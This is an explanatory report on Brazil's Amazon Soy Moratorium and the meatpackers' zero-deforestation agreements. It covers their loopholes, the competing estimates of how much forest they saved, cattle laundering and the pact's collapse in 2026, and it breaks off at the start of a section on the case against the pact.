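The easiest way round the block was to sell to a company outside the pact. The signatories had about 87% of the market for the biome's soy in 2020/21. The block covered roughly 10% of production, or about 2 million tonnes, so the companies with the other 13% could have bought all of it. *Moratória da Soja* says that they possibly did, and attributes the rise in violations to them. Farmers still lost money, since Rajão and colleagues say that these buyers usually paid less. How well the block deterred clearing would have depended on the size of that discount.

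A signatory could also end up with blocked soy through an indirect supplier, a farm or dealer that sells to the company's supplier rather than to the company. If a cooperative outside the pact buys Santa Rita's crop and mixes it with other beans, a trader who buys the mixture has no farm name to check. The Working Group responded by recruiting the middlemen, some of whom joined in 2021. ABIOVE's 2025 study includes cooperatives, grain dealers and farm-supply resellers among the pact's members. Recruitment helped only with the dealers who agreed to join, and those whose business was buying blocked soy at a discount had good reason to stay out.

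Farmers with more than one property could also get round the list, because the signatories refused only soy from the listed property and could still buy from its owner's other farms. If Santa Rita's owner has a second farm with a clean record, she can put that farm's name on the paperwork for Santa Rita's beans, much as ranchers disguise the origin of cattle. GMWatch, a campaign site on genetically modified food, republished an investigation that reported a loophole through which major traders could effectively avoid the pact. The investigation raised the possibility that soy linked to forest destruction was reaching world markets, but that does not establish how much.

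Auditors could look for false origins in a trader's purchase records. A better test would be to compare what each farm sold with what its fields could have grown. The industry later considered having traders refuse only the soy from the offending plot if the farm had a clearing permit. It said it would have to create a system to check volumes against yields, which suggests it did not have one.

Landholders declare their own boundaries in the registry, so Santa Rita's owner could register the farm as two properties, with the 32 hectares in the smaller one, and keep most of her crop off the list. To guard against this, the Working Group matched plots against several sources, which for 2022/23 were the federal and state registries, a 2017 copy of the state registry, and two databases from INCRA, the federal land agency. The old copy could show a farm's boundaries from before the owner redrew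 them.

The many maps also overlap a good deal, as ABIOVE warns, so one piece of land can appear as several properties. This may be why ABIOVE counted 2,168 offending properties in Mato Grosso alone, while Rajão and colleagues give 2,000 for the whole biome.

The rule did not cover clearing for anything other than soy. Santa Rita's owner could fell another 500 hectares for cattle or maize without putting the farm on the list, as long as she grew no soy there. The Working Group aimed to separate soy from deforestation, and it reported that 95.4% of the land cleared in the monitored municipalities since 2008 had not been planted with soy. That figure includes forest that soy farmers felled for pasture, because it is based on how the land was used, not on who cleared it. The group kept checking old clearings each season, so if Santa Rita's owner converted her new pasture to soy ten years later,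 the farm would go on the list then.

The 5,000-hectare threshold left a smaller gap, since the municipalities below it had only 2.1% of the biome's soy in 2020/21. The Working Group also redrew the monitored area every year, so it would start checking a new soy region once enough farmers had moved in, and would count their earlier clearings too.

The group left out much more land by excluding protected areas, Indigenous lands and land-reform settlements, which it said were public areas under the care of government agencies. In the monitored municipalities, these areas contained 759,219 hectares of clearings above the minimum size, more than a quarter of the total. The guide to the methods also says that the clearings outside the survey show no evidence of a link with soy. That is weak reassurance about these areas, since the survey didn't check them for violations.

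PRODES also limited what the pact could protect. It covers only land that was forest in images from 1988, so it leaves out natural grassland and forest that has grown back since. In the northern states of Roraima and Amapá, soy was spreading mostly onto native vegetation that PRODES does not map, which farmers could plough up without breaking the pact.

Even the edge of the Amazon biome was uncertain. The Working Group used an official map from 2003 at a scale of 1:5,000,000, on which a millimetre represents five kilometres. The government published a map twenty times more detailed in 2019, but the group had not adopted it by the 2021/22 crop. The new boundary would have brought 52,325 hectares cleared from 2009 to 2019 into the biome. It would also have moved 16 soy fields into the Cerrado, but the group kept those fields under the rules while it decided what to do.

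## How much deforestation did the Soy Moratorium prevent?

The Soy Moratorium probably prevented several thousand square kilometres of deforestation in its first ten years, though some of that clearing may have moved to other parts of Brazil. The estimates come from comparisons with places outside the moratorium or from an economic model.

The simplest evidence is the share of new soy planted on newly cleared forest. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs et al., 2015) compared soy expansion in the Amazon before and after the pact. Before it, 30% of the new soy area came from clearing forest. Afterwards about 1% did, according to a press release reprinted by TerraDaily. Soy production in the Amazon grew from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to UC Santa Barbara, but most of the new fields replaced pasture. The Soy Working Group's counts for 2008 to 2021 imply a higher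 forest share of 3.5%, which is still far below 30%.

Soy prices and government enforcement were changing in the same years, so this sharp change does not prove that the moratorium worked. A farmer who bought pasture in 2009 instead of felling trees may have wanted to avoid the traders' block list or a government fine, or the pasture may have been cheap. A count of forest converted directly to soy also misses land that has been cleared but not yet planted with soy.

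Gibbs and colleagues had partial evidence against the suggestion that the government deserved the credit. In 2014, nearly a quarter of Amazon clearing in Mato Grosso and almost a third in Pará took place on registered properties, where the authorities could have identified the landholder. Most of this clearing was illegal. If the law and the registry were enough to explain why soy farmers held back, other landholders should have held back too. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Study shows Brazil's Soy Moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon* (2015), the release that announced the paper, claimed that the pact worked much better than government policy alone. But soy farmers generally have more capital at stake than ranchers, so the same law may have deterred them more. To separate the two explanations, researchers needed to estimate how much forest would have been cleared for soy without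 the moratorium.

### Three comparisons at once

Heilmayr, Gibbs and colleagues published the main attempt to estimate how much deforestation the moratorium prevented in December 2020. They placed a grid of points two kilometres apart over the belt where farms meet forest. For each forested point, they used yearly land-cover maps made from satellite images to see whether and when it was cleared between 2002 and 2016. Their main analysis used 279,360 points, all in the Legal Amazon.

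The study compared clearing before and after 2006. It also compared the Amazon biome with the neighbouring part of the Cerrado, where the federal plan against deforestation applied but the moratorium did not. The table shows clearing on land suitable for soy.

| Forest suitable for soy | Cleared per year before the pact | Cleared per year, 2006–2016 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
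| Amazon biome | 3.2% | 1.1% | −2.1 |
| Cerrado within the Legal Amazon | 2.7% | about 1.3% | about −1.4 |

Clearing fell on both sides of the border, but by about 0.7 points more in the Amazon. After adjusting for other differences between the places, Heilmayr and colleagues put the extra fall at 0.70 ± 0.37. (Their margins are 95% confidence intervals.)

The Amazon biome might have drawn more attention from inspectors and journalists after 2006 even without the moratorium, so the third comparison was between land suitable for soy and land that was not. Extra scrutiny of the whole biome should have reduced clearing on both kinds of land, while the moratorium should have reduced it mainly where soy will grow. On unsuitable land, clearing fell by only 0.13 points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

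Economists call this a triple-difference design. The estimate is:

(change on Amazon soy land − change on Cerrado soy land) − (change on other Amazon land − change on other Cerrado land)

With the figures above, that comes to −0.70 − (−0.13), or −0.57 percentage points a year. Heilmayr and colleagues estimated the differences together, controlling for local conditions and for year-to-year variation in each state, and got −0.66 ± 0.32.

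With the pact in place, landholders cleared about 1.1% of the soy-suitable forest each year. The pact lowered the annual rate by 0.66 percentage points, so without it they would have cleared about 1.1 + 0.66 = 1.76%. That is a cut of a little over a third. The published figure, which takes each year separately, is 35 ± 16%. The results imply that the region had roughly 300,000 square kilometres of this forest in 2005, so the pact prevented nearly 2,000 square kilometres of clearing in the first year and slightly less each year as the forest shrank. Heilmayr and colleagues estimate that it prevented 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres of clearing over the decade.

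This result holds only if, without the moratorium, the gap between soy land and other land would have changed by the same amount on both sides of the biome border. The gaps moved together from 2002 to 2006, which supports this assumption, but four years is a short record.

In one check that went less well, clearing on soy land in the Cerrado, where there was no pact, still fell by 0.42 ± 0.23 points more than on other land. Heilmayr and colleagues suggest that enforcement may have hit well-capitalised soy farmers harder than ranchers. The triple difference subtracts this effect correctly only if it was equally strong in the Amazon biome. It may have been stronger there, because in 2008 the government began to publish a blacklist of Amazon municipalities with heavy deforestation, and the central bank made farm credit in the biome conditional on obeying environmental law. The pact still had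 an effect when Heilmayr and colleagues added both measures to their model, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanations but not any enforcement that they had no data on.

### Is 18,000 square kilometres believable?

The total comes to about 1,800 square kilometres a year over a decade, which is a lot for a crop that occupied so little of the biome. In the year before Greenpeace's campaign, soy spread into more than 1,600 square kilometres of recently cleared forest, according to Environmental News Network. The average over a longer period was much lower. Amazon soy fields grew by a million hectares between 2001 and 2006, and if 30% of that came from forest, soy directly replaced about 600 square kilometres of forest a year.

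Soy's growth after the pact gives another rough check. The soy area in the biome grew from about 1.2 million hectares in 2004–05 to about 3.6 million in 2014–15. If farmers had kept taking 30% of their new land from forest, they would have cleared around 7,000 square kilometres for soy. That is below the low end of the estimated range, though the range covers a slightly different period.

The two calculations can both be right if farmers would have planted much more soy without the pact. The pact may also have discouraged people who never grew soy. Ranchers and speculators sometimes clear forest hoping to sell the pasture to soy farmers later, and the pact removed those potential buyers for land cleared after the cut-off date. Heilmayr and colleagues think this happened, but their evidence is weak. Clearing of forest that had not become soy by 2017 fell slightly more in the Amazon than in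 more distant parts of the Cerrado, and the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.08). The lower half of their range (9,000 to 18,000 square kilometres) is therefore more plausible than the upper half.

### How much the government contributed

The pact nominally covered the whole biome, but it did not reduce clearing everywhere. Heilmayr and colleagues divided the soy-suitable forest in Mato Grosso and Pará by whether the Soy Working Group monitored the area and whether the property was in the rural land registry.

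| Situation | Change in yearly clearing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Pact in force, no monitoring, property not registered | −0.16 (could be zero) |
| Property registered, no pact | −0.05 (could be zero) |
| Pact and monitoring | −1.14 |
| Pact and registration | −1.15 |
| Pact, monitoring and registration | −1.53 |

Farmers seem to have ignored the traders' threat where they were unlikely to be caught, and the state's registry where no buyer was using it. The threat worked only in combination with the state's maps and registry.

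These figures probably overstate what monitoring and registration would do elsewhere, because neither was assigned at random. The Working Group monitored municipalities that already had a lot of soy, where the pact could have the most effect. Landholders who wanted to sell to the signatories had a reason to register, and they may already have decided to stop clearing.

Yearly clearing of soy-suitable forest in the Amazon biome fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2002 and 2016. Even taken at face value, the pact's estimated effect of 0.66 points accounts for only a quarter of that decline. Across the whole Legal Amazon, clearing fell by 0.46 ± 0.44 points after the federal plan began in 2004. Heilmayr and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that public policies reduced Amazon deforestation by 54%. That figure and their own 35% cover different land and different years, so it makes no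 sense to add them or use them to rank the two policies.

*Expansion of soybean farming into deforested areas in the amazon biome*, a study of 287 municipalities over eight years, also attributes the fall in deforestation mainly to government programmes, and concludes that the pact then helped to break the link between clearing and soy. The study dates the break to 2008, which it treats as the pact's launch. But the traders had announced the pact in 2006, and the blacklist and the credit rule also date from 2008, so the timing can't show which of the three was responsible.

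### Did the clearing move somewhere else?

Leakage can distort this kind of estimate as well as undermine the policy itself. Suppose the pact stops a farmer from clearing a square kilometre in the Amazon, so he clears one in the Cerrado instead. The total loss of forest is unchanged, but a researcher who uses the Cerrado as the comparison would see clearing fall in the Amazon and rise in the Cerrado, and would wrongly credit the pact with saving forest.

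Heilmayr and colleagues therefore looked for signs of displaced farmers. They reasoned that farmers who could no longer expand in the Amazon would prefer land nearby, so clearing should have risen most in the Cerrado close to the border. Along the border as a whole, clearing was no worse on soy land within 100 kilometres than on soy land farther away, but in Mato Grosso, the main soy state, it was worse. An earlier study by Moffette and Gibbs had also found leakage there. According to Pede's summary of that study in *Soybean expansion in the Brazilian Amazon* (2021), the pact led to 31% more soy in the part of the state's Cerrado nearest the border, but farmers planted most of it on old pasture.

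So some soy farming probably moved into the Cerrado within Mato Grosso, but it damaged less native vegetation than the word "leakage" suggests. It is harder to tell whether soy farmers moved to more distant parts of the Cerrado, where the crop was also spreading. Heilmayr and colleagues found no part of the Cerrado where clearing rose on soy land relative to other land after 2006, but they accept that their method cannot detect leakage that spreads thinly through national or world markets.

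Some critics worry more about leakage inside the Amazon. Daniel Nepstad, a forest ecologist who founded the Earth Innovation Institute, told Mongabay that nobody yet knew whether the pact's effect on deforestation was "positive or negative". He said the price of pasture where soy was still allowed soared, bringing a lot of money to the frontier. If enough of the ranchers who sold their pasture used the money to clear cheaper forest elsewhere, the pact could have caused more deforestation than it prevented.

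*Spatial spillover effects from agriculture drive deforestation in Mato Grosso, Brazil* (Kuschnig, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, 2021) modelled forest loss in the state's 141 municipalities from 2006 to 2017 and found a pattern that fits this account. Forest loss was higher in the neighbours of municipalities with more cropland, but not in those municipalities themselves. Kuschnig and colleagues called the moratorium a moderate success against direct clearing but said it could not deal with indirect clearing.

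Kuschnig and colleagues' results don't show that the pact caused the indirect clearing. Their data begin in 2006, so they can't be compared with an earlier period, and soy was already pushing ranchers into the forest before the pact. Pede cites an estimate that soy had contributed indirectly to almost a third of Amazon forest loss since 2002. She also cites Gollnow and colleagues' study of individual properties in Mato Grosso, which found that this kind of displacement was more common from 2004 to 2008 than in the two years after. The size of Kuschnig and colleagues' effect is also hard to accept, because according to their model, weakening cropland's effect on neighbouring municipalities by a tenth would have prevented about three-quarters of the clearing it predicts for 2017.

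Heilmayr and colleagues found no increase in clearing for uses other than soy, either in the Amazon part of their study area or just across the border. This counts against Nepstad's argument but doesn't rule it out. They excluded the deep interior of the Amazon because clearing there has different causes, and ranchers looking for cheap forest might well have gone there.

### A trade model and a smaller saving

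In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the leakage that local comparisons miss. They used a model of the world economy in which farmers in different regions compete for land, labour and customers. They ran it for 2011 to 2016, first with no restrictions on clearing in Brazil, then with a ban on turning forest into farmland in every Amazon municipality where the pact's signatories bought at least 75% of the soy exports.

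In the second run, farmland in those municipalities becomes scarce. Rents and crop prices rise, so clearing forest becomes more profitable in places without a ban. The ban saves 409,000 hectares (4,090 square kilometres) of forest where it applies, but 53% of this is offset by extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil, mostly in parts of the Amazon where the signatories had a smaller share of the market. The net saving in Brazil is 194,000 hectares, about 4% of the country's forest loss in those years.

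Very little of the clearing moves abroad, because Brazil's main competitor in the Chinese market is the United States, where farmers can grow more soy on existing farmland. Extra forest loss in other countries comes to about 13,000 hectares, just over 3% of the gross saving.

Before leakage, the model's saving is about 820 square kilometres a year. Heilmayr and colleagues' central estimate is 1,800 and their lower bound is 900. The gap has several causes:

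- **Coverage.** Villoria and colleagues assume that the pact has no effect at all where the signatories' share is below 75%. Heilmayr and colleagues average over all soy-suitable forest in their study area, including places where the signatories were weaker.
- **Years.** The model leaves out the pact's first five years.
- **Missing causes of clearing.** The model contains no fires, land disputes or local politics, and it tends to underestimate how much forest and cropland change. A ban can't prevent clearing that the model never predicted.
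- **Strictness.** In the model, nobody in a covered municipality can clear forest for any kind of farming. The real pact let landholders clear for cattle, so on this point the model exaggerates the saving.

More fundamentally, Heilmayr and colleagues measured clearing that had happened and inferred the pact's effect from it, while Villoria and colleagues assumed that the pact worked in certain places and calculated what should follow. Their 53% follows from assumptions about how farmers respond to prices and how productive new land is. The main result held when they varied these assumptions, but nobody has observed the displaced clearing on the ground.

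If the model's leakage rate applied to the whole decade, Brazil's net saving would be about 8,500 square kilometres rather than 18,000. The rate should fall as a pact covers more land, because displaced farmers have fewer places to go. In the model, it drops to 47% when traders also carry out their other no-deforestation pledges across Brazil. The improvement is small because the protected share of the country's forest rises only from 10% to 13%.

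### The evidence that it made no difference

Pede's master's thesis at the University of São Paulo is the best evidence against the pact. She compared land on either side of the biome border in Mato Grosso, mostly within 56 kilometres of it. This design, called regression discontinuity, assumes that places just across a line from each other differ only in the rule that changes there. That is fairly plausible here because the official border cuts through a broad belt where rainforest gradually gives way to savanna, and both sides were under the same state government and federal plan.

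She took almost 215,000 plots of 100 hectares that were entirely forest at the end of 2006 and measured the average area of soy on them from 2007 to 2014. Plots on the Amazon side averaged 0.24 hectares of soy, and those on the other side averaged 0.22. After she adjusted for location, soil and the municipal blacklist, the difference was −0.05 hectares, which could easily be due to chance. The result held when she narrowed or widened the strip.

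On the Cerrado side, farmers could clear forest, plant soy and sell it to Cargill without breaking the pact, yet hardly any did. Whatever held them back, perhaps low prices or the fear of fines, could also have held back their neighbours in the Amazon, which weakens the case for crediting the traders.

But the thesis's null result does not rule out a large effect. The margin of error runs from −0.29 to +0.19 hectares, and the Amazon side had 0.24 hectares of soy per plot, so the moratorium could have prevented more than half of the conversion there without the test finding a significant effect. Pede also had no period before the moratorium to compare against in this test. If Amazon farmers had been turning forest into soy faster than their neighbours until 2006, equal rates afterwards would be a sign that something had held them back.

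Her measure also misses much of the pact's possible effect. Forest that a rancher cleared in 2010 and still used as pasture in 2014 does not count, so the test can't detect whether the pact discouraged people from clearing land to sell to soy farmers later. Her result also comes from a strip along the border, so it is weak evidence about farms 200 kilometres inside the biome. Pede makes this last point herself and says her findings are not comparable with the larger estimates.

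Her other results are easier to reconcile with theirs. When she included land that was already open in 2006, soy had expanded onto 1.8 more hectares per 100 on the Amazon side than across the border. Near the border, farmers in the Amazon also converted more pasture to soy after 2006, although she found no such effect in the state as a whole. Soy growers evidently had plenty of old farmland to expand onto. This helps explain why so few of them needed the forest, and it means the pact restricted them less than it seemed to.

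In an earlier thesis at the Norwegian School of Economics, Svahn and Brunner used the same border but measured all deforestation instead of soy alone. They compared 39 municipalities in Mato Grosso from 2003 to 2013, and Pede lists their work among the studies that found a decrease after the pact. The two theses suggest that the result depends a good deal on what researchers measure. Studies of total clearing tend to find an effect, while the one that counted only soy on former forest did not.

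### Who produced the estimates

The researchers who have studied the pact most closely are a small group, and several have worked together. Holly Gibbs and Lisa Rausch co-wrote both the 2015 and 2020 studies. Rachael Garrett, one of Villoria's co-authors, had earlier published with Heilmayr. *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, a later paper by Rausch, Reis and colleagues, forecasts how much forest the end of the pact puts at risk, but it takes the size of the pact's effect from the 2020 study, so it is not a new test of that effect.

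Organisations that want to protect forests provided some of the money and support for these studies. The Norwegian government's forest and climate programme and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, an American charity, helped pay for the 2020 study. The National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, lists the first study among its own publications in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium, 2015* (2015). Pede had a grant from a Brazilian government agency and support from Brazil's Instituto Escolhas.

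None of this shows that anyone distorted the results, and Heilmayr and colleagues made theirs easy to check by publishing the data and *Replication code for "Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation"*. A bigger limitation is that their estimate and Villoria and colleagues' stop in 2016, and Pede's stops in 2014. Yearly clearing in the Brazilian Amazon more than doubled between 2012 and 2019, and in 2020 it passed 11,000 square kilometres. The studies therefore mostly cover years when the government supported the pact, and they can't show how much forest it protected once that support had weakened.

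## Why did the agreements with meatpackers achieve less?

Pasture covers about 49 million hectares of the Amazon, nearly ten times as much as soy (Rausch and Gibbs 2022, *Brazil's Beef and Soy Moratoria on Deforestation*). If the Soy Moratorium's method had worked equally well on cattle, it would have saved far more forest. Brazil's largest meatpackers made a similar promise in 2009, three years after the soy traders. But they checked only the ranch that sold them an animal, and most cattle in the Amazon pass through two or three ranches before slaughter.

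### A campaign and a prosecution

Greenpeace published *Slaughtering the Amazon* on 1 June 2009, after a three-year investigation. As with soy, it traced the product to famous brands. Because cattle also yield leather and tallow, these included Adidas and BMW as well as food retailers such as Carrefour. Greenpeace said that four of the five largest beef exporters had bought cattle from ranchers linked to forced labour, and that a slaughterhouse owned by one of the four, Bertin, took cattle from an illegal ranch on Indigenous land.

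Meanwhile, federal prosecutors in Pará had spent two years investigating the industry. They sued ranchers who had cleared forest illegally and the slaughterhouses that bought from them. They also used the threat of lawsuits to get Brazilian retailers to boycott those slaughterhouses (Gibbs, Munger and colleagues, 2015, *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?*). In July, meatpackers in Pará began signing legally binding settlements with the prosecutors.

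The agreement with Greenpeace came a few months later. JBS, now the world's largest meat company, committed to it in late September, after Bertin and Marfrig had done so, according to Meatinfo's *JBS commits to Amazon deforestation moratorium* (2009). Those three companies and Minerva signed it in October, and people called it the G4 agreement.

The campaign therefore deserves less credit for the meatpacker agreements than for the soy pact. PROFOR (2018), a World Bank forest programme, called the prosecutors' action an important impetus that the soy pact had lacked. The packers faced lawsuits, lost orders and bad publicity within the same few months, so nobody can say whether the publicity alone would have been enough.

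| | G4 agreement with Greenpeace | Settlements with prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | JBS, Marfrig, Minerva and Bertin | Nearly 75% of inspected meatpackers in the Amazon by 2022 |
| Clearing that rules out a ranch | Any after October 2009 | Illegal clearing after 2008 |
| Area | Amazon biome | Legal Amazon, but in practice mainly the biome |
| Other grounds for refusal | Indigenous or protected land, slave labour, no entry in the rural land registry | Much the same |
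| Indirect suppliers | Covered, with a deadline of 2011 | Covered on paper |
| Penalty for the packer | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, possibly court |

Whether a rule banned all clearing or only illegal clearing mattered less than it seems. Rausch and Gibbs report that 97% of registered properties had already been cleared beyond the Forest Code's limit, so nearly all further clearing on them was illegal. The choice of rule mattered mainly on the frontier, where some landholders could still clear forest legally.

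Both agreements were stricter than the soy pact on one point. Forbidden clearing anywhere on a ranch disqualified the whole ranch as a supplier, even if no cattle grazed on the cleared part, whereas a soy farmer could clear land for other uses and keep selling soy.

Enforcement was weak under both agreements. The prosecutors could take a packer to court, but they preferred to publicise audit results, partly to avoid discouraging other companies from signing. Greenpeace could only criticise or leave, and it left in 2017, citing continued violations by all three remaining companies (JBS had bought Bertin).

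### How a calf from a cleared pasture reaches the slaughterhouse

Some ranches breed calves, others rear them, and others fatten them for slaughter. If a rancher clears forest inside the Cachoeira Seca Indigenous territory in Pará and breeds cattle there, either agreement bars JBS from buying from him.

When 50 of his young males are a year old, he sells them to a second rancher outside the territory, who has cleared no forest since 2008. The permit for the journey gives the date and the animals' sex and age. The second rancher fattens them with 200 others of the same age. Eighteen months later he offers 80 to JBS, which compares his property with maps of deforestation, Indigenous land and government embargoes, finds nothing wrong, and buys them. The permit for this second journey describes the 80 animals but doesn't say where they lived before.

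This is cattle laundering. Even with both permits, an investigator couldn't prove it, because the 80 animals might include all 50 from Cachoeira Seca or none of them.

Human Rights Watch's *Brazil* (2025), the release for the report *Tainted*, describes five cases of this pattern. Illegal ranches in Cachoeira Seca and in Terra Nossa, a settlement for small farmers, supplied cattle to ranches outside those areas, which then sold cattle to JBS. The ages and sexes of the cattle listed in the permits matched, but Human Rights Watch (2025) said it could not definitively establish that the same animals had reached JBS.

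Ranchers in Pará told Gibbs and colleagues that laundering was common and accepted. A typical remark was "The cows are not embargoed, only the land." Ranchers who didn't want to bother with laundering could sell to a slaughterhouse that made no checks.

### Why the packers had less control than the soy traders

Soy traders bought most of the Amazon crop directly from the farmers who grew it, but slaughterhouses deal directly with only about a quarter of the region's ranchers. Slaughterhouses also usually buy cattle as they need them, without long-term contracts, so a rancher has less to lose by upsetting a slaughterhouse than a soy farmer has by upsetting a trader he relies on for credit.

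The ranches further back in the supply chain are numerous, and they clear more forest. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* (zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues, 2022) examined Minerva's exports of live cattle. Half of the ranches that sold to the company had bought from 20 or more other properties, and one had bought from 1,334. The paper also cites research showing that indirect suppliers to slaughterhouses with zero-deforestation promises were 1.42 times as likely to deforest as direct suppliers, which were the ones the packers checked.

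The state already has much of the information needed to check the rest. Ranchers must file a transport permit whenever cattle move between farms, so the permits could show which ranches supply which, though not the history of any one animal. But the authorities treat the permits as sensitive and don't make them freely available to packers. JBS has publicly supported opening them up, while others in the industry argue that ranchers would then move more cattle without permits. The soy traders mostly didn't need such records, because soy doesn't move from farm to farm.

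The packers also failed to act together. The soy traders joined at almost the same time and used a common block list. Meatpackers signed one by one over more than a decade, and each had to monitor its own suppliers, so a ranch that JBS refused could try a competitor with laxer checks. In 2020 some packers, campaign groups and the prosecutors formed Beef on Track, a partnership that wrote common monitoring rules. A handful of the largest slaughterhouses took part, but more than a hundred others did not.

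Foreign customers also had less influence. Brazilians eat about 70% of the country's beef, and Europe takes 18.8% of the exports, according to the Associated Press's *Meat-packer JBS faces complaints filed in Europe*. On those figures, Europe buys less than 6% of Brazil's beef. A European boycott could embarrass JBS, but most of the beef would still have a market.

### What the agreements changed

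JBS published far more about its purchases than its competitors did, and Gibbs and colleagues used those records to study four JBS slaughterhouses in southeastern Pará. The plants handled 30% of the state's slaughter. The records covered almost 55,000 purchases between October 2008 and December 2013, and the researchers matched 79% of them to properties on a map.

In 2009, 36% of the ranches that supplied these plants had recent deforestation, meaning a clearing of at least 6.25 hectares in the previous two years, but by 2013 only 4% did. Deforestation was falling across the region anyway, so Gibbs and colleagues also tested whether a ranch with recent clearing was less likely to make a sale, after allowing for its fixed characteristics and for changes from year to year. Recent clearing made no difference before the agreements, but by 2013 it cut the chance of a sale to JBS roughly in half.

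The effect on the land registry was even larger. Pará had required ranchers to register since 2006, but when the packers signed the G4 agreement, only 2% of the plants' purchases came from registered properties. By the end of 2013, the share was 96%. Of the 56 JBS suppliers interviewed, 85% said they had registered in order to sell to the company.

This is good evidence that JBS changed which ranches it bought from, but weaker evidence that the agreements saved forest. Ranches that began supplying JBS after the agreements had forest on only 15% of their land on average, compared with 21% for those that stopped. About a third of the new suppliers had almost no forest left, so they could easily comply. Clearing rates from 2010 to 2012 were about 50% lower on the new suppliers' land than on the former suppliers', but Gibbs and colleagues did not claim to know how much of that difference the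 agreements caused.

*Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage* (Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, 2017) estimated the agreements' effect on the forest itself, using differences in when the rules reached different parts of Pará and Mato Grosso. The timing varied because packers signed at different times and bought slaughterhouses from other companies. The study found that the agreements prevented about 6% of deforestation on properties that registered early, but clearing rose by a matching amount on those that registered later. By the end of 2014, the average effect on forest around the signatories' slaughterhouses was zero.

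This would happen if ranchers avoided clearing forest on their registered land and cleared elsewhere instead. But landholders who planned to clear may also have delayed registering, which would make the displacement look larger than it was.

*Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon could be halved* (2023) gives a later, more favourable estimate. Levy, Cammelli and colleagues tested how clearing in each part of the Brazilian Amazon from 2010 to 2018 varied with the share of the cattle market belonging to companies with zero-deforestation promises. They estimated that the G4 agreement had prevented 7,000 ± 4,000 square kilometres of cattle-driven deforestation, or 15 ± 8%. That is less than half of Heilmayr and colleagues' central estimate for the soy pact, although cattle occupy far more land.

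The two cattle results are not directly comparable. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs studied two states and stopped in 2014, while Levy and colleagues covered the whole Brazilian Amazon for four more years and credited the savings to the G4 agreement alone. Rausch and Gibbs, who knew of both findings, called the evidence inconclusive. The agreements probably saved some forest, but much less than JBS's cleaner purchase records would suggest.

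Levy and colleagues also estimated that if every packer had adopted and carried out an effective promise, this would have prevented 24,000 ± 13,000 square kilometres of clearing, about half of all cattle-driven deforestation. The estimate is an extrapolation from partial coverage, and its range is wide.

JBS's early improvement may not have lasted. Rausch and Gibbs wrote in 2022 that the prosecutors' audits, then done only in Pará, and other research had found high levels of non-compliance among slaughterhouses, including JBS's. They were not surprised, because violations brought essentially no penalties.

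Good audit results can also be weak evidence about deforestation. Minerva Foods told Earthsight, an investigative group, that its most recent audits had found 100% compliance. But the 80 animals in the example above would pass an audit limited to direct purchases.

### Still waiting to trace the calves

The G4 packers missed their 2011 deadline for indirect suppliers by many years. In 2021 JBS launched an online platform where ranchers can check the ranches that supply them. JBS then said that every direct supplier would have to use the platform from 1 January 2026, according to Euromeat News' *JBS brings forward zero deforestation targets*.

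JBS's promise was weaker than it sounded. In a statement to Earthsight, the company said that suppliers register on the platform and "can indicate" where their animals came from, so a rancher could register without proving where each calf was born. A source told Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative journalism team, that it was "impossible" for JBS, by January 2026, to refuse all cattle not tracked from birth, because it might run short of animals. JBS replied that only a compulsory national identification system would definitively solve the problem.

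After Human Rights Watch published *Tainted*, JBS defended its buying by saying it followed the Beef on Track rules. Human Rights Watch's *JBS Still Can’t Root Out Illegal Ranches From Its Supply Chain* (2025) pointed out that those rules do not track indirect suppliers.

In December 2023, Pará announced its own compulsory system, under which ranchers would put an electronic tag on every animal so that the authorities could follow it from birth to slaughter. Ranchers were to start by 1 January 2026 and finish a year later. The Cattle Site's *JBS begins tracking Amazon cattle with 123,000+ ear tags* (2025) reported that JBS had supplied 123,765 tags by September 2025, of which 65,902 were on animals. Pará has about 26 million cattle, so roughly one in 400 had a tag from JBS.

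On 1 December 2025 the state's animal health agency confirmed the January start. The next day Governor Helder Barbalho postponed the deadline to 31 December 2030. According to Human Rights Watch's *Delay on Tracing Cattle Endangers Brazil's Amazon* (2026), he complained that international markets had not rewarded Pará for its work. State officials had earlier described tagging as a way to compete for customers in the European Union and Japan. The environmental group Imaflora said the state was responding to ranchers' complaints about practical difficulties (Mano, 2025, *Brazil Amazonian state postpones cattle tracking key to preventing deforestation*). The federal government plans to ban the movement of untagged cattle, but not until 2033.

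In November 2026 a coalition of campaign groups and lawyers tried a different approach, filing 14 complaints in Britain, Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands against JBS and its banks, investors and advisers. The coalition argues that money from cattle raised on illegally cleared land is the proceeds of crime, so financial firms that deal with JBS have duties under money-laundering law. Because this argument depends on where JBS gets its finance, it would apply even if Europeans ate no Brazilian beef.

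The complaints rely on a study that the coalition commissioned from the research group AidEnvironment, which links JBS's suppliers to more than 6.5 million hectares of Amazon deforestation. No court or regulator has tested the claims, according to The Rio Times' *Beef Giant JBS Faces Laundering Complaints* (2026). JBS rejects them and says it has not received the data or the method. It says it has monitored its Amazon suppliers since 2010 and automatically blocks farms with illegal deforestation. About 3.4 million of the hectares, just over half, are tied to direct suppliers. If that figure is correct, and much of the clearing was illegal and came after the cut-off date, JBS's checks are also failing on the ranches it already monitors, and tagging calves would solve only part of the problem.

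## Why did the Soy Moratorium collapse in 2026?

Brazil's largest soy traders left the moratorium in January 2026, days after Mato Grosso began withholding tax benefits from companies that took part. In August the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was lawful but let the state keep withholding the benefits, and there is no sign that any trader has rejoined. Farm groups had pressed for years to end the moratorium, and some of their arguments were good.

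### The case against the pact

The traders refused to buy soy grown on recently cleared land, even where the Forest Code had allowed the owner to clear it, and they set no end date. Together they bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy, so their rule had much of the force of a law, although no legislature had passed it.

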